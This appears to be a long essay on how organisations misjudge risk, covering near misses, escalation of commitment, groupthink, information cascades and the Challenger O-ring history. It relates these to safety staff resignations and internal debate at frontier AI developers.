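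Feynman had a larger record for the booster rockets. NASA's range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and believed that special care might bring the figure below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that these rockets had carried no people, and that crewed flight relied on engineering judgement rather than numerical probabilities. The objection was partly fair, since people do take more care over a rocket with a crew. But the officials also appealed to NASA's history of success, so they were using the past record selectively. If engineering judgement was the better guide, they also had to explain why the engineers thought failure was so much more likely than they did.

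Hot gas had damaged rubber seals in the booster joints on earlier flights, and officials had taken the safe return of those flights as evidence that the next would be safe. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. The comparison is not exact, because NASA was unsure of the odds and could learn a little about them from each flight, while a player of Russian roulette already knows them.

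Feynman's better argument was that NASA had more evidence than whether each shuttle came back. He reasoned that if the risk had been 1 in 100,000, engineers should have seen almost nothing but perfect flights, yet they had seen troubles and near failures. Suppose, for illustration, that a seal would be damaged on one flight in 100 if engineers understood the joint properly, and on one flight in five if they did not. One damaged seal would then favour the explanation that they did not understand the joint by a factor of 20, far outweighing the evidence from 24 safe landings. Officials discarded their most useful evidence when they counted damaged seals as part of a success.

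Officials even treated the damage as reassuring. On one flight, gas had eaten a third of the way into a seal. Because a test had shown that a seal would not fail until the cut was three times as deep, they said they had "a safety factor of three". Feynman disagreed and compared the seal to a bridge. Engineers may build a bridge to hold three times its expected load, to allow for surprises. But if a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor at all, because its designers did not expect it to crack.

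Something similar happened to the engines' turbine blades. NASA's rule was to certify a part for a given running time only if two samples had each run twice that long without failure, and American aviation regulators counted a cracked blade as a failure. When cracks turned up after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set 1,375 seconds as the limit for all such blades, which left no margin. Eventually officials proposed to count only a completely broken blade as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman conceded that cracks might grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them, but the evidence was thin. Three engines had run for a long time with a few cracked blades, and none of the blades had snapped.

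Feynman found a much better approach among the people who checked the shuttle's flight software. A separate group tested each new version as though it were a hostile customer. These tests had found errors only about six times, and each time staff treated the error as very serious and studied how it had arisen. They judged the software by these tests, where a failure could not hurt anyone, rather than waiting for a flight to go wrong. Managers had recently suggested cutting the tests back because they seemed unnecessary so late in the programme. Feynman opposed this because even a small change to one part of a program can cause errors in another.

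Feynman wrote that NASA's managers might have understated the risk to protect the agency's funding, or they might have sincerely believed their low estimate and been badly out of touch with their engineers. In either case, a run of successful flights made the estimate easier to defend.

### When organisations notice their near misses

Some organisations do treat near misses as warnings. BYU's *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) describes a study by Dillon, Tinsley, the business professor Peter Madsen and Edward Rogers, chief knowledge officer at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. They examined records of in-flight anomalies on uncrewed NASA missions from 1989 to 2010. NASA was more likely to recognise near misses, rather than count them as successes, when its leaders emphasised safety over other goals and stressed the project's importance.

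The study cannot prove that the leaders' emphasis was the cause, because NASA's leaders tend to talk more about safety after an accident, when engineers are more alert anyway. Still, the finding suggests that the effect Dillon and Tinsley saw in the laboratory can vary, and that the same organisation can be better or worse at recognising when it has been lucky.

Airline accidents are so rare that an airline can learn little from its own. A 2016 study by Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley of US carriers between 1990 and 2007 found that airlines became safer after accidents, including other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without clear signs of danger. This matches the experiments on "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses, and it is stronger evidence because it concerns what companies did rather than what volunteers said they would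 do. It also shows that reporting systems are likely to fall short when an incident looks harmless, because staff may report it and nobody may act on it.

Tinsley writes that many man-made disasters, if not most, follow near misses. Even if she is right, most near misses may not lead to disaster, and an organisation that halted work after every one would get little done. It would have to judge which ones reveal a serious weakness. To do so, it can consider how close each came to causing harm and whether anyone can explain it. By Feynman's standard, the damaged seals were alarming mainly because nobody understood why the damage varied so much from flight to flight.

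### Investing more in a failing course

A near miss gives people a reason to think they were right. Escalation of commitment is thought to happen even when the news is plainly bad.

In 1976 the organisational psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play a senior finance executive. Half of them chose which of two divisions, consumer or industrial products, should receive $10 million for development. He told the others that someone else had chosen. Staw then showed each student five years of results, in which the chosen division had done either well or badly, and gave them another $20 million to divide between the two divisions. Students whose own choice had done badly gave that division about $13 million on average, while those who had inherited the same failure gave it about $9 million. Staw concluded that people put more money into a failing investment they chose because they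 want to justify their earlier decision.

Later attempts to repeat this have had mixed results. Michał Białek and colleagues (Economics and Business Review, 2021) gave a Polish translation of Staw's scenario to 425 people and analysed the answers of 365, after dropping those who had finished implausibly fast or slowly. Participants put more money into whichever division was doing well, and it made no difference who had made the first choice. The sample was about 50% larger than Staw's, so chance is not a very convincing explanation for the different result. But Staw had asked the responsible students to justify their first choice in writing, and Białek and colleagues left this out because they thought it made the result harder to interpret. If people escalate in order to defend a decision, having to defend it in writing may be an important part of the cause.

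*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), whose plan was registered in advance, found partial support for Staw. In Martens and Orzen's economic experiment, *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (2021), people's reactions to bad news depended on whether it involved a financial loss and whether they had made the investment themselves. A 2012 meta-analysis by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues, which pooled several decades of research, found that being responsible for the first decision tended to increase commitment. This average may be too high, because journals have often been reluctant to publish studies that find no effect.

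Researchers also disagree about what Staw measured. Students who chose consumer products presumably thought that division had better prospects, whereas some of the students who inherited the decision would have chosen the other division. The two groups therefore differed in their beliefs as well as their responsibility. In 2009 Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues argued that this difference in preference explains much of the effect. On their account, people keep investing because they still think their first choice was the better one, and they may not be protecting their pride at all.

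It is also unclear whether people responsible for a failure look for good news more than others do. In three experiments, Schultze, Schulz-Hardt and a colleague (2012) found that they searched for information in much the same way as people who were not responsible. Giving a project team more balanced reports will not help much if the team was already reading them. Staw and Itamar Simonson reported in 1992 that several techniques reduced escalation, including holding people accountable for how they decided rather than for the result. However, a 2021 attempt to reproduce the effects of accountability failed, according to FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a catalogue of replications.

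There is clearer evidence for the related sunk-cost effect, in which people continue with something because of money or effort they cannot get back. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, had people work to earn a lottery ticket, then offered to swap it for one that was better in every respect. Nobody had a financial reason to refuse, yet 23 percent kept the worse ticket. About a third of this was due to the endowment effect, people's tendency to value something more once they own it. The design rules out the excuse that the failing option might still succeed, which is seldom possible in real projects.

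### When persisting makes sense

Finishing a project can make economic sense even if starting it was a mistake. Suppose a company has spent $80 million on a plant that will be worth $30 million when finished and nothing if abandoned, and that finishing it will cost another $20 million. The company will lose $70 million if it carries on and $80 million if it stops, so it should carry on. An outsider who looked only at the total spending would think the company was wasting more money on a failed project.

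The same reasoning explains some experimental results. In many early studies of sunk costs, the projects that had used the most money were also the closest to completion. In 1993, Donald Conlon and Howard Garland varied spending and completion separately and found that people responded mainly to how close the project was to completion. That is often sensible, because a nearly finished project usually needs less money to complete.

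Persisting with a project can also be rational for a manager even when it is bad for the organisation. Cancelling the project would reveal that the manager was wrong to approve it, so the manager may continue and hope that it recovers. This explanation, which Chandra Kanodia and colleagues set out in 1989, assumes that the manager knows more about the project than the people judging its results, but not that the manager is biased. It suggests that organisations should make it less damaging for managers to admit mistakes.

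*The Escalation of Commitment to a Course of Action*, Tahmisoglu and Ganzetti's summary of Staw's 1981 article, notes that Staw recognised "escalation" might be a label for ordinary decisions that happened to turn out badly. In a favourite example of escalation, described in *Vicarious entrapment*, the Long Island Lighting Company set out in 1965 to build a nuclear power station for about $70 million. It spent more than $6 billion, and the plant never operated commercially. But if the company believed each time that a little more money would finish the job, each decision could have passed the test in the example above. The mistake would then lie in its forecasts of the remaining cost, and the company would have needed better forecasts, not more willingness to quit. To tell whether this was escalation or poor forecasting, we would need to know what its managers expected at each stage, and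 whether a newcomer with the same information would have agreed.

Developers deciding whether to continue with a dangerous technology must also consider harm to people outside the company. *Harm to others reduces the sunk-cost effect* (Hamzagic, Derksen and colleagues, 2020) found that past investment swayed people less when continuing would hurt somebody else. This is encouraging, but researchers tell participants in such an experiment about the harm, while developers who have counted their near misses as successes may not know there is any.

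## How agreement in a group goes untested

Colleagues can correct a developer who misreads the evidence, but only if they say what they know and what they doubt. Often they don't, and the group agrees on a decision that nobody has really tested. An outsider reading the minutes would struggle to tell this agreement from one reached after a proper argument.

Researchers have distinguished four ways that a group's agreement can go untested. People may give in to social pressure, discuss only the facts they all share, follow whoever spoke first, or keep quiet because each thinks nobody else has doubts.

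### Four kinds of untested agreement

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch showed American students a line and asked which of three others was the same length. People working alone almost never got it wrong. But each student sat in a group whose other members were secretly working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer aloud before the student's turn. Students gave the group's answer about 37 percent of the time on those rounds, although roughly a quarter of them never did. When students could write their answers privately, the errors fell by about two thirds, so many of those who conformed must have known the right answer. When one other member of the group answered correctly, the errors fell to about a quarter of their usual level.

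The result held up when Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated the experiment in Switzerland. They reported in 2023 that 33 percent of answers followed the group, or 25 percent when they paid participants for correct answers. Engineers in a design review have more reason than strangers judging lines to trust their own judgement, but they also risk their careers by disagreeing.

A group can fail even when everyone speaks freely. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. One candidate had eight good points and the others had four each. When every member read all the information, 83 percent of groups chose the best candidate. In other groups, each member read a different two of that candidate's eight good points. The members together still had all the information, but only 18 percent of these groups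 chose the best candidate.

Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. Part of the explanation is simple arithmetic. Suppose that each of four members has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know. The chance that somebody mentions a fact known to all four is

1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76

but for a fact that only one of them knows it is just 0.30. Discussion therefore tends to repeat what people already had in common. In 2012 Li Lu and colleagues pooled 65 studies and found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Sharing more facts is only a partial cure. Tobias Greitemeyer and Stefan Schulz-Hardt found in 2003 that people often stuck to their first preference even after they had seen everything, because they gave more weight to facts that supported it.

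Following earlier speakers can mislead a group of perfectly rational people. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described this in 1992 as an information cascade. Suppose some engineers have to decide whether a product is safe, and they start out thinking it equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Each has run her own test, which gives the right answer two times out of three. They announce their verdicts in turn without revealing their test results, and anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced goes with her own test.

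The first two engineers say "safe", and the third can work out that both their tests came out safe. If her own test indicated danger, the odds that the product is safe are

2 × 2 × ½ = 2

or two to one, so she should say "safe" as well. But she would have said that whatever her test had shown, so the fourth engineer learns nothing from her verdict and faces the same choice. Everyone after that also says "safe". Twenty people may end up agreeing on the strength of two tests.

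If the first two engineers disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the next two start afresh. Each pair therefore has a 4/9 chance of starting a correct cascade and a 1/9 chance of starting a wrong one, and the chance that the group eventually settles on the wrong answer is

(1/9) ÷ (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5

Adding more engineers does not improve this. If 21 engineers instead wrote down their test results and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than 6 percent of the time.

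Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in 1997 with volunteers who each saw one ball drawn from an urn and took turns guessing which of two urns it had come from. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the draws made one possible. In 2007 Jacob Goeree and colleagues ran much longer sequences of 20 or 40 people and found that cascades usually broke, because someone eventually trusted their own draw over the crowd. A colleague who trusts their own evidence over the group's view can be useful for the same reason.

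Finally, everyone in a group can have doubts while each person believes they are the only one. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked Princeton students how comfortable they were with drinking habits on campus. On an 11-point scale, the students rated their own comfort at about 5.3 on average and guessed that the average student's was about 7. James Westphal and Michael Bednar found in 2005 that outside directors of American firms also underestimated how many fellow directors shared their worries about the firm's strategy. This made them less likely to speak up, and their firms were more likely to persist with a strategy that was doing badly.

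A manager who wants to test an agreement needs to know which of these is happening. A secret ballot makes it easier to resist pressure and reveals doubts, but it cannot bring out a fact that only one person knows. A devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the plan, may not know that fact either. Having everyone write down their evidence before anyone speaks would prevent the cascade in the example, but people who fear their boss may still leave things out.

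### Janis and the Bay of Pigs

The Yale psychologist Irving Janis offered a broader theory in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972, revised 1982). He used the term "groupthink" to describe how loyal members of a cohesive group come to value unity and agreement so much that they stop looking for problems with the group's plans, without being threatened.

Cohesion was the main condition in his model, but he did not think it was enough. The group also had to have organisational faults, such as isolation from outside advice, a leader who pushed a favoured option, no methodical way of making decisions, or members from similar backgrounds. A stressful situation increased the risk, particularly if the group had recently failed or saw little hope of finding a better plan than the leader's.

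Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members overestimate their group, believing it to be invulnerable and morally right. They close their minds by explaining away warnings and by treating opponents as too weak or stupid to worry about. The other four suppress disagreement. Members censor themselves, take silence for consent and put pressure on anyone who objects, and some appoint themselves "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information from the leader. The group then considers too few options, ignores the risks of the one it prefers, searches poorly for information and makes no plan for failure.

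He built the theory largely on the Bay of Pigs. In April 1961 about 1,400 Cuban exiles, trained by the CIA, landed in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro, whose forces defeated them within three days. President John F. Kennedy and his advisers had approved a plan with obvious weaknesses. For example, if the landing failed, the exiles were supposed to escape to the Escambray mountains, about 80 miles away across swamps.

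Janis relied heavily on memoirs by Kennedy's aides. One of these aides, the historian Arthur Schlesinger, had opposed the invasion in private memos but said little in the meetings, and later reproached himself for it. The president's brother Robert took Schlesinger aside and told him the decision was made and he should not press his objections. Janis saw this as a clear case of a mindguard. He contrasted the invasion decision with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when much the same group argued more openly, partly because Kennedy had changed how the group worked, and reached what Janis considered a good decision.

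### Testing the theory

Janis had chosen his cases knowing how they turned out, so other psychologists tried to produce groupthink in the laboratory. In 1977 Matie Flowers varied the cohesion of small groups and the behaviour of their leaders. Groups whose leader announced a preferred solution at the start proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts, but cohesion made no difference.

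In a 1998 review of 25 years of research, James Esser found a similar pattern. The evidence that cohesion causes harm was weak and inconsistent, but the evidence was better for some of the organisational faults, especially a leader who promotes his own solution. Marlene Turner and Anthony Pratkanis reviewed the research the same year and concluded that little evidence supported the full model. Few studies had tested more than a couple of its conditions, and researchers disagreed about whether groupthink required all the conditions or only some.

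In experiments, Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues found that cohesive groups made worse decisions when something threatened the group's image. Their decisions improved when the researchers gave them an excuse for doing poorly, by telling them that background music might distract them. This suggests that the members were partly protecting the group's reputation, which is a narrower claim than Janis's.

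In a 1992 study, Philip Tetlock and colleagues had raters code historians' accounts of several decisions, including some of Janis's cases. The raters broadly agreed with Janis about which groups had shown groupthink. Faults in a group's procedures predicted groupthink, but cohesion and stress did not.

Records that Janis could not have seen have also changed the account of the Bay of Pigs. In 1984, Lucien Vandenbroucke published notes by Allen Dulles, who ran the CIA at the time. They show that planners expected Kennedy to send American forces if the invasion was about to fail, although he had ruled this out. The planners avoided raising the matter for fear of hardening his refusal. A CIA assessment from November 1960, released decades later, had concluded that a landing of this kind could not succeed without help from the Pentagon. Historians have found no record that anyone told Kennedy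 about it.

In 1998 the organisational researcher Roderick Kramer used newer evidence to argue that Kennedy had been thinking mainly about politics. Kennedy had attacked the previous administration for being weak on Cuba, and cancelling its invasion plan would have been embarrassing. He also wanted to hide American involvement, so he rejected the original landing site, near the mountains, and chose a quieter one. Kramer also argued that Lyndon Johnson heard serious dissent about Vietnam, another of Janis's cases, and escalated the war anyway.

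Groupthink therefore explains less of the Bay of Pigs than Janis believed. Schlesinger's silence fits the theory well. But the CIA's planners deliberately withheld an important belief, and Kennedy may have understood some of the risks and accepted them for political reasons. Making his advisers less close-knit would have solved neither problem.

People still blame cohesion despite the reviews. In *Analysis of NASA's Post-Challenger Response and Relationship to the Columbia Accident*, Gregory, Marcellino and Moyer (2006) applied groupthink to both shuttle disasters under the heading "When Too Much Cohesion is a Perilous Thing". But almost any group has some of the symptoms, so a fair test of groupthink must include decisions that turned out well, as must a fair test of individual biases. The best-supported part of Janis's theory is the modest claim that groups examine fewer options when the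 leader states a preference early and make worse decisions when their procedures are poor.

### When doubters leave

A group can also become more uniform without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that 40 of a company's 100 safety staff have serious doubts about its plans. If 20 of them leave and nobody else does, the proportion with doubts falls to 25 percent. The psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in 1987 that organisations normally become more uniform in this way, because people join places that suit them, employers choose people who fit, and those who do not fit leave.

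Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have lost several staff in this way. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling much more capable systems, resigned the next month and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. In August 2024 Kokotajlo told *Fortune* that only around 16 remained of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of human-level AI at OpenAI. That is a former employee's estimate, but a loss that large could change what the remaining staff hear from one another.

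Leike moved to Anthropic, whose founders had also left OpenAI. Moves like this can make both companies more uniform, as worried people gather at one and less worried people stay at the other. Jacob Coxon, who trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, described such a difference when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff did understand the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

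Anthropic's alignment science lead, Evan Hubinger, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger, putting the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, said that more senior employees were more concerned. These posts are better evidence of opinion inside the company than Coxon's resignation, because they came from people who had stayed. They also make simple groupthink an unlikely explanation, since nobody was suppressing the idea that the work was dangerous. If any belief was going untested, it was that Anthropic had to continue because others would be worse. In *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*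 (Mills, 2026), Coxon says there was sometimes "maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China.

Coxon's own evidence is limited. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and he told Mills that he had not seen it compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He worried that pressure to race would lead it to do so in future. He had little financial reason to exaggerate, since he left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, though he still held a stake in OpenAI.

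Neither company replied to the Associated Press before it published its report, carried by MPR News as *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Anthropic had recently said that it was acting to put safety before speed when the two conflicted. *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), by the technology blogger paddo, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. But Coxon thought a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, while Amodei wanted to slow development without halting it. Amodei argued that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk, according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026).

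David Robinson's criticism of OpenAI, published on 3 October 2026, was more about how the company worked. He had been there for three and a half years and written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that his former colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices". But he thought they were not taking enough care as the company rushed from one launch to the next. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power stations, where several layers of protection keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

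OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure that models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. That same week it had shelved the launch of a model that failed the company's safety tests, so its staff could evidently still stop a launch. But Robinson's wider complaint was about a method that relies on finding problems and fixing them afterwards, and one cancelled launch does not refute it.

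Outsiders can't estimate opinion inside a company by counting such resignations. Most people who leave say nothing in public, and some don't choose to leave. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) mentions reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, with no known connection to Robinson. Silence can mean that staff are content, that the doubters have already left, or that doubters are staying but not speaking up. According to Nolan, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow automated AI development, but even that figure includes only those willing to sign. A repeated anonymous survey would be much better, if it also followed up the people who left.

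### Leaving or objecting from within

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked safety-minded staff to leave frontier AI companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, because it could conflict with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He admitted that motivated reasoning had once led him to play down the risks so that he could keep doing work he loved. He also acknowledged that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. Bengio is also recruiting such people for efforts like LawZero, a non-profit he founded that develops what it considers safer AI.

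The case for staying at an AI company is that insiders can change decisions that outsiders only hear about later. In an online discussion, *safety researchers should take public stance*, a Google DeepMind researcher argued that public criticism would probably go unnoticed or reduce his influence at work. He preferred to circulate memos and show colleagues worrying examples of AI behaviour. A critic replied that researchers mislead politicians about how dangerous the situation is when they talk cheerfully in public about their technical work and leave out their alarm. He also doubted that researchers had much influence inside a company that would not let them mention that alarm.

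They disagree partly about how many others feel the same way. The DeepMind researcher said he would be surprised if more than 50 employees, out of thousands, could be persuaded to call publicly for a halt, while his critic thought that even 12 respected people at one company could shift opinion there. An Anthropic employee in the same discussion wrote that he would probably quit if he thought large numbers of people at other companies shared his views and would act on them. People in his position may be misjudging each other, as the Princeton students did. But some of the disagreement is real. Another participant, who worked at OpenAI, thought the chance of AI killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades was tiny.

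Asch's experiments offer limited evidence about how a colleague's departure affects those who remain. In one version, the student's ally joined the majority partway through, and the student's errors rose to about the level of students who had never had an ally. In another, the ally left the room, and errors also rose, but by less. If workplaces are similar, a colleague who leaves openly over safety weakens the remaining doubters less than one who stays and gives in, but one who stays and keeps objecting helps them more than either.

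The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that objections carry more weight when the person making them might leave. An employee who decides to stay could therefore write down in advance what would make them resign, and show it to someone outside the company. That would make their objections more credible and make it harder for them to keep finding reasons to stay, as Bengio says he did for years.

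## Normalisation of deviance: the Challenger and Columbia accidents

NASA lost two space shuttles to faults it had known about for years, even though engineers at the agency and its contractors had voiced doubts about the shuttle. Challenger broke apart during launch in January 1986 and Columbia during its return to Earth in February 2003, each with seven people aboard. Diane Vaughan spent most of a decade studying the Challenger accident and later helped to investigate the loss of Columbia. She attributed both accidents to the normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of warning signs as normal.

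### How a warning becomes normal

Normalisation of deviance happens in a cycle. A part behaves in a way its designers did not expect. Engineers study the damage, find a likely cause and calculate that the part can withstand such damage. Managers accept the risk and the shuttle flies. When it returns safely, engineers compare the next case with that experience instead of with the original design, so slightly worse damage looks like a small extension of what they have already seen.

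Small extensions add up. If each review accepted 20 percent more damage than the one before, ten reviews would accept

1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2

times the original amount, although nobody had ever approved a large increase.

In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why engineers did not see where this was leading. Their evidence was mixed, because a flight with damage was often followed by one with little or none, which suggested that they had fixed the problem. Unusually bad damage seemed to come from circumstances unlikely to recur. Frequent damage became routine, and engineers began to read it as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted. Every mission also had some fault, so a new one was not alarming in itself. Tight schedules and budgets discouraged long studies of ambiguous problems, and structural secrecy left senior officials dependent on the project teams' own assessments.

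### The O-rings, 1981 to 1986

Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, the second as a backup, and putty was supposed to shield the rings from hot gas. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, found that neither NASA nor the boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had expected the gas to touch the rings, so any burn on a ring was a deviation by their own standard.

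In a 1977 pressure test, before the shuttle had flown, the joint opened slightly, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close. Thiokol's engineers did not believe the opening would cause serious trouble. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He drafted two more memos of protest over the next 15 months, and the Rogers Commission found no reply to either.

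Gas first burned a ring in flight in November 1981, on the shuttle's second mission. It eroded the ring, which was just over a quarter of an inch thick, to a depth of 53 thousandths of an inch (1.3 mm). Thiokol suspected that the cause was holes in the putty, which could focus the gas into a jet. Nobody raised the damage at the next flight's readiness review. In December 1982, after more tests, Marshall accepted that the backup ring might not seal once the joint had opened. It reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle, and NASA then waived its rule that such a part must have a backup. Many managers still believed that the backup ring would work in all but the worst cases.

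In February 1984 a flight came back with burned rings in two joints. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 90 thousandths of an inch from a ring, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring would still seal with 95 thousandths missing. NASA approved the next flight on that basis. The acceptable damage had risen from zero to 90 thousandths of an inch, with a margin of about 5 percent.

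One of NASA's safety checks made the damage more common. Technicians tested the joints for leaks by pumping air between the rings, and the air blew holes in the putty. The rocket nozzle joints had problems on 12 percent of flights when the test pressure was 50 pounds per square inch, 56 percent at 100 and 88 percent at 200. Thiokol and NASA knew about the connection, but kept the higher pressure out of a reasonable worry that the putty could hide a faulty ring in a test at lower pressure.

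In January 1985 a shuttle took off after three exceptionally cold nights, with the joints between its booster segments at 53°F (12°C). Gas blew past the main ring in two of these joints, and for the first time heat reached a backup ring. Thiokol reported that cold had made this more likely and that it might happen again on the next flight. It called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable".

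Five months later, Thiokol staff took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight. The main ring had never sealed, and gas had eaten away 171 thousandths of an inch of it, nearly twice the supposed maximum. The backup ring had held, but gas had eroded it too. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, a formal order to deal with the problem before flying, and then waived it for six flights in a row. He reasoned that a weak leak test had missed a ring that could never have sealed, and that a stronger test would catch the next one. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Rogers Commission, suggested to him that if the analysis had been wrong about this joint, it was suspect for the others too.

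By then some engineers no longer accepted the damage as normal. Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol wrote to his vice president on 31 July 1985 that the company had been mistaken to keep flying "without fear of failure", and that a similar burn in a joint between segments could kill the crew. Thiokol set up a task force to work on the problem. In August, managers from Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on the whole history of the damage and advised that it was safe to keep flying while the work went on. In October Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, wrote a report that began with the word "HELP!" and described the task force's delays.

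In December Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem in its tracking system, although nobody had solved it. Brian Russell, who drafted the request, later told the commission he did so "because I was asked to do it." On 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's last launch, somebody at Marshall marked the problem as closed. Mulloy said this was a clerical error.

### The night before the launch

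On 27 January forecasters expected an air temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. Thiokol's engineers in Utah were alarmed, and that evening the company advised NASA not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest they had been on any flight. Thiokol had never before recommended against a launch. Thirty-four people at three sites joined the telephone conference that followed, according to *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, an account by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance.

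Boisjoly argued that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joint in time. Thiokol had squeezed O-rings between metal plates and then moved the plates apart to mimic the joint opening at ignition. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not recovered after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. But Boisjoly testified to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that, when asked to quantify his concern, he had said he couldn't.

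NASA's objections had some merit. Gas had also blown past a ring on a flight at 75°F, so temperature was not the only cause. The data gave no specific reason to set the limit at 53°F, and Thiokol was defending its new limit with the same charts it had used to support earlier launches. Mulloy complained that the company was inventing a launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights without one, and asked whether it expected him to wait until April. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice.

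Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about 30. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson repeated their case until they felt nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager present, then told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers agreed to recommend launching, although by Boisjoly's account no engineer had spoken in favour of it.

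Lund later explained that he had changed his mind because Marshall had reversed the burden of proof. Marshall had always made Thiokol defend its claim that the boosters were ready to fly, but that night, in Lund's words, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Thiokol could not do so, and Lund noticed the reversal only several days later.

The burden of proof mattered that night because the evidence was thin. Nobody had tested a complete joint at 31°F or colder, so the launch would have stopped if Thiokol had needed to show that the joint would work. Thiokol instead had to show that it would fail, and the lack of tests counted in favour of launching. Years of accepted damage had made this demand more likely, since managers already assumed that the boosters were fit to fly.

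### What the temperatures could have shown

That evening the participants compared temperatures only for flights on which the rings had suffered damage. Those ranged from 53°F to 75°F without any obvious pattern. The undamaged flights, which they left out, make the pattern much clearer. According to the Rogers Commission, all four flights with joints at 63°F or below had damage in the joints between segments, compared with only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. One of those 20 provides no evidence, because its boosters sank, which leaves seven damaged flights out of 23. If temperature had made no difference, the probability that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven was

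7/23 × 6/22 × 5/21 × 4/20 ≈ 0.004

or about 1 in 250. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because it uses a dividing line chosen after looking at the data. It is still a strong reason to suspect the cold.

In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley went further and estimated the risk at a given temperature. They used logistic regression, which assumes that the probability of damage, p, depends on the temperature, T, as follows:

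ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + bT

"Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle: Pre-Challenger Prediction of Failure" uses the records of earlier flights to estimate how much colder weather raised the odds of O-ring damage, assuming that each degree of cooling multiplies the odds by the same factor. It combines this with an estimate of how often damage would lead to disaster, and puts the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at no less than 13 percent at 31°F, the joint's temperature at launch. Waiting until the joint was 60°F would have cut the risk to about 2 percent. The 13 percent figure is uncertain because it extends the pattern to 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight.

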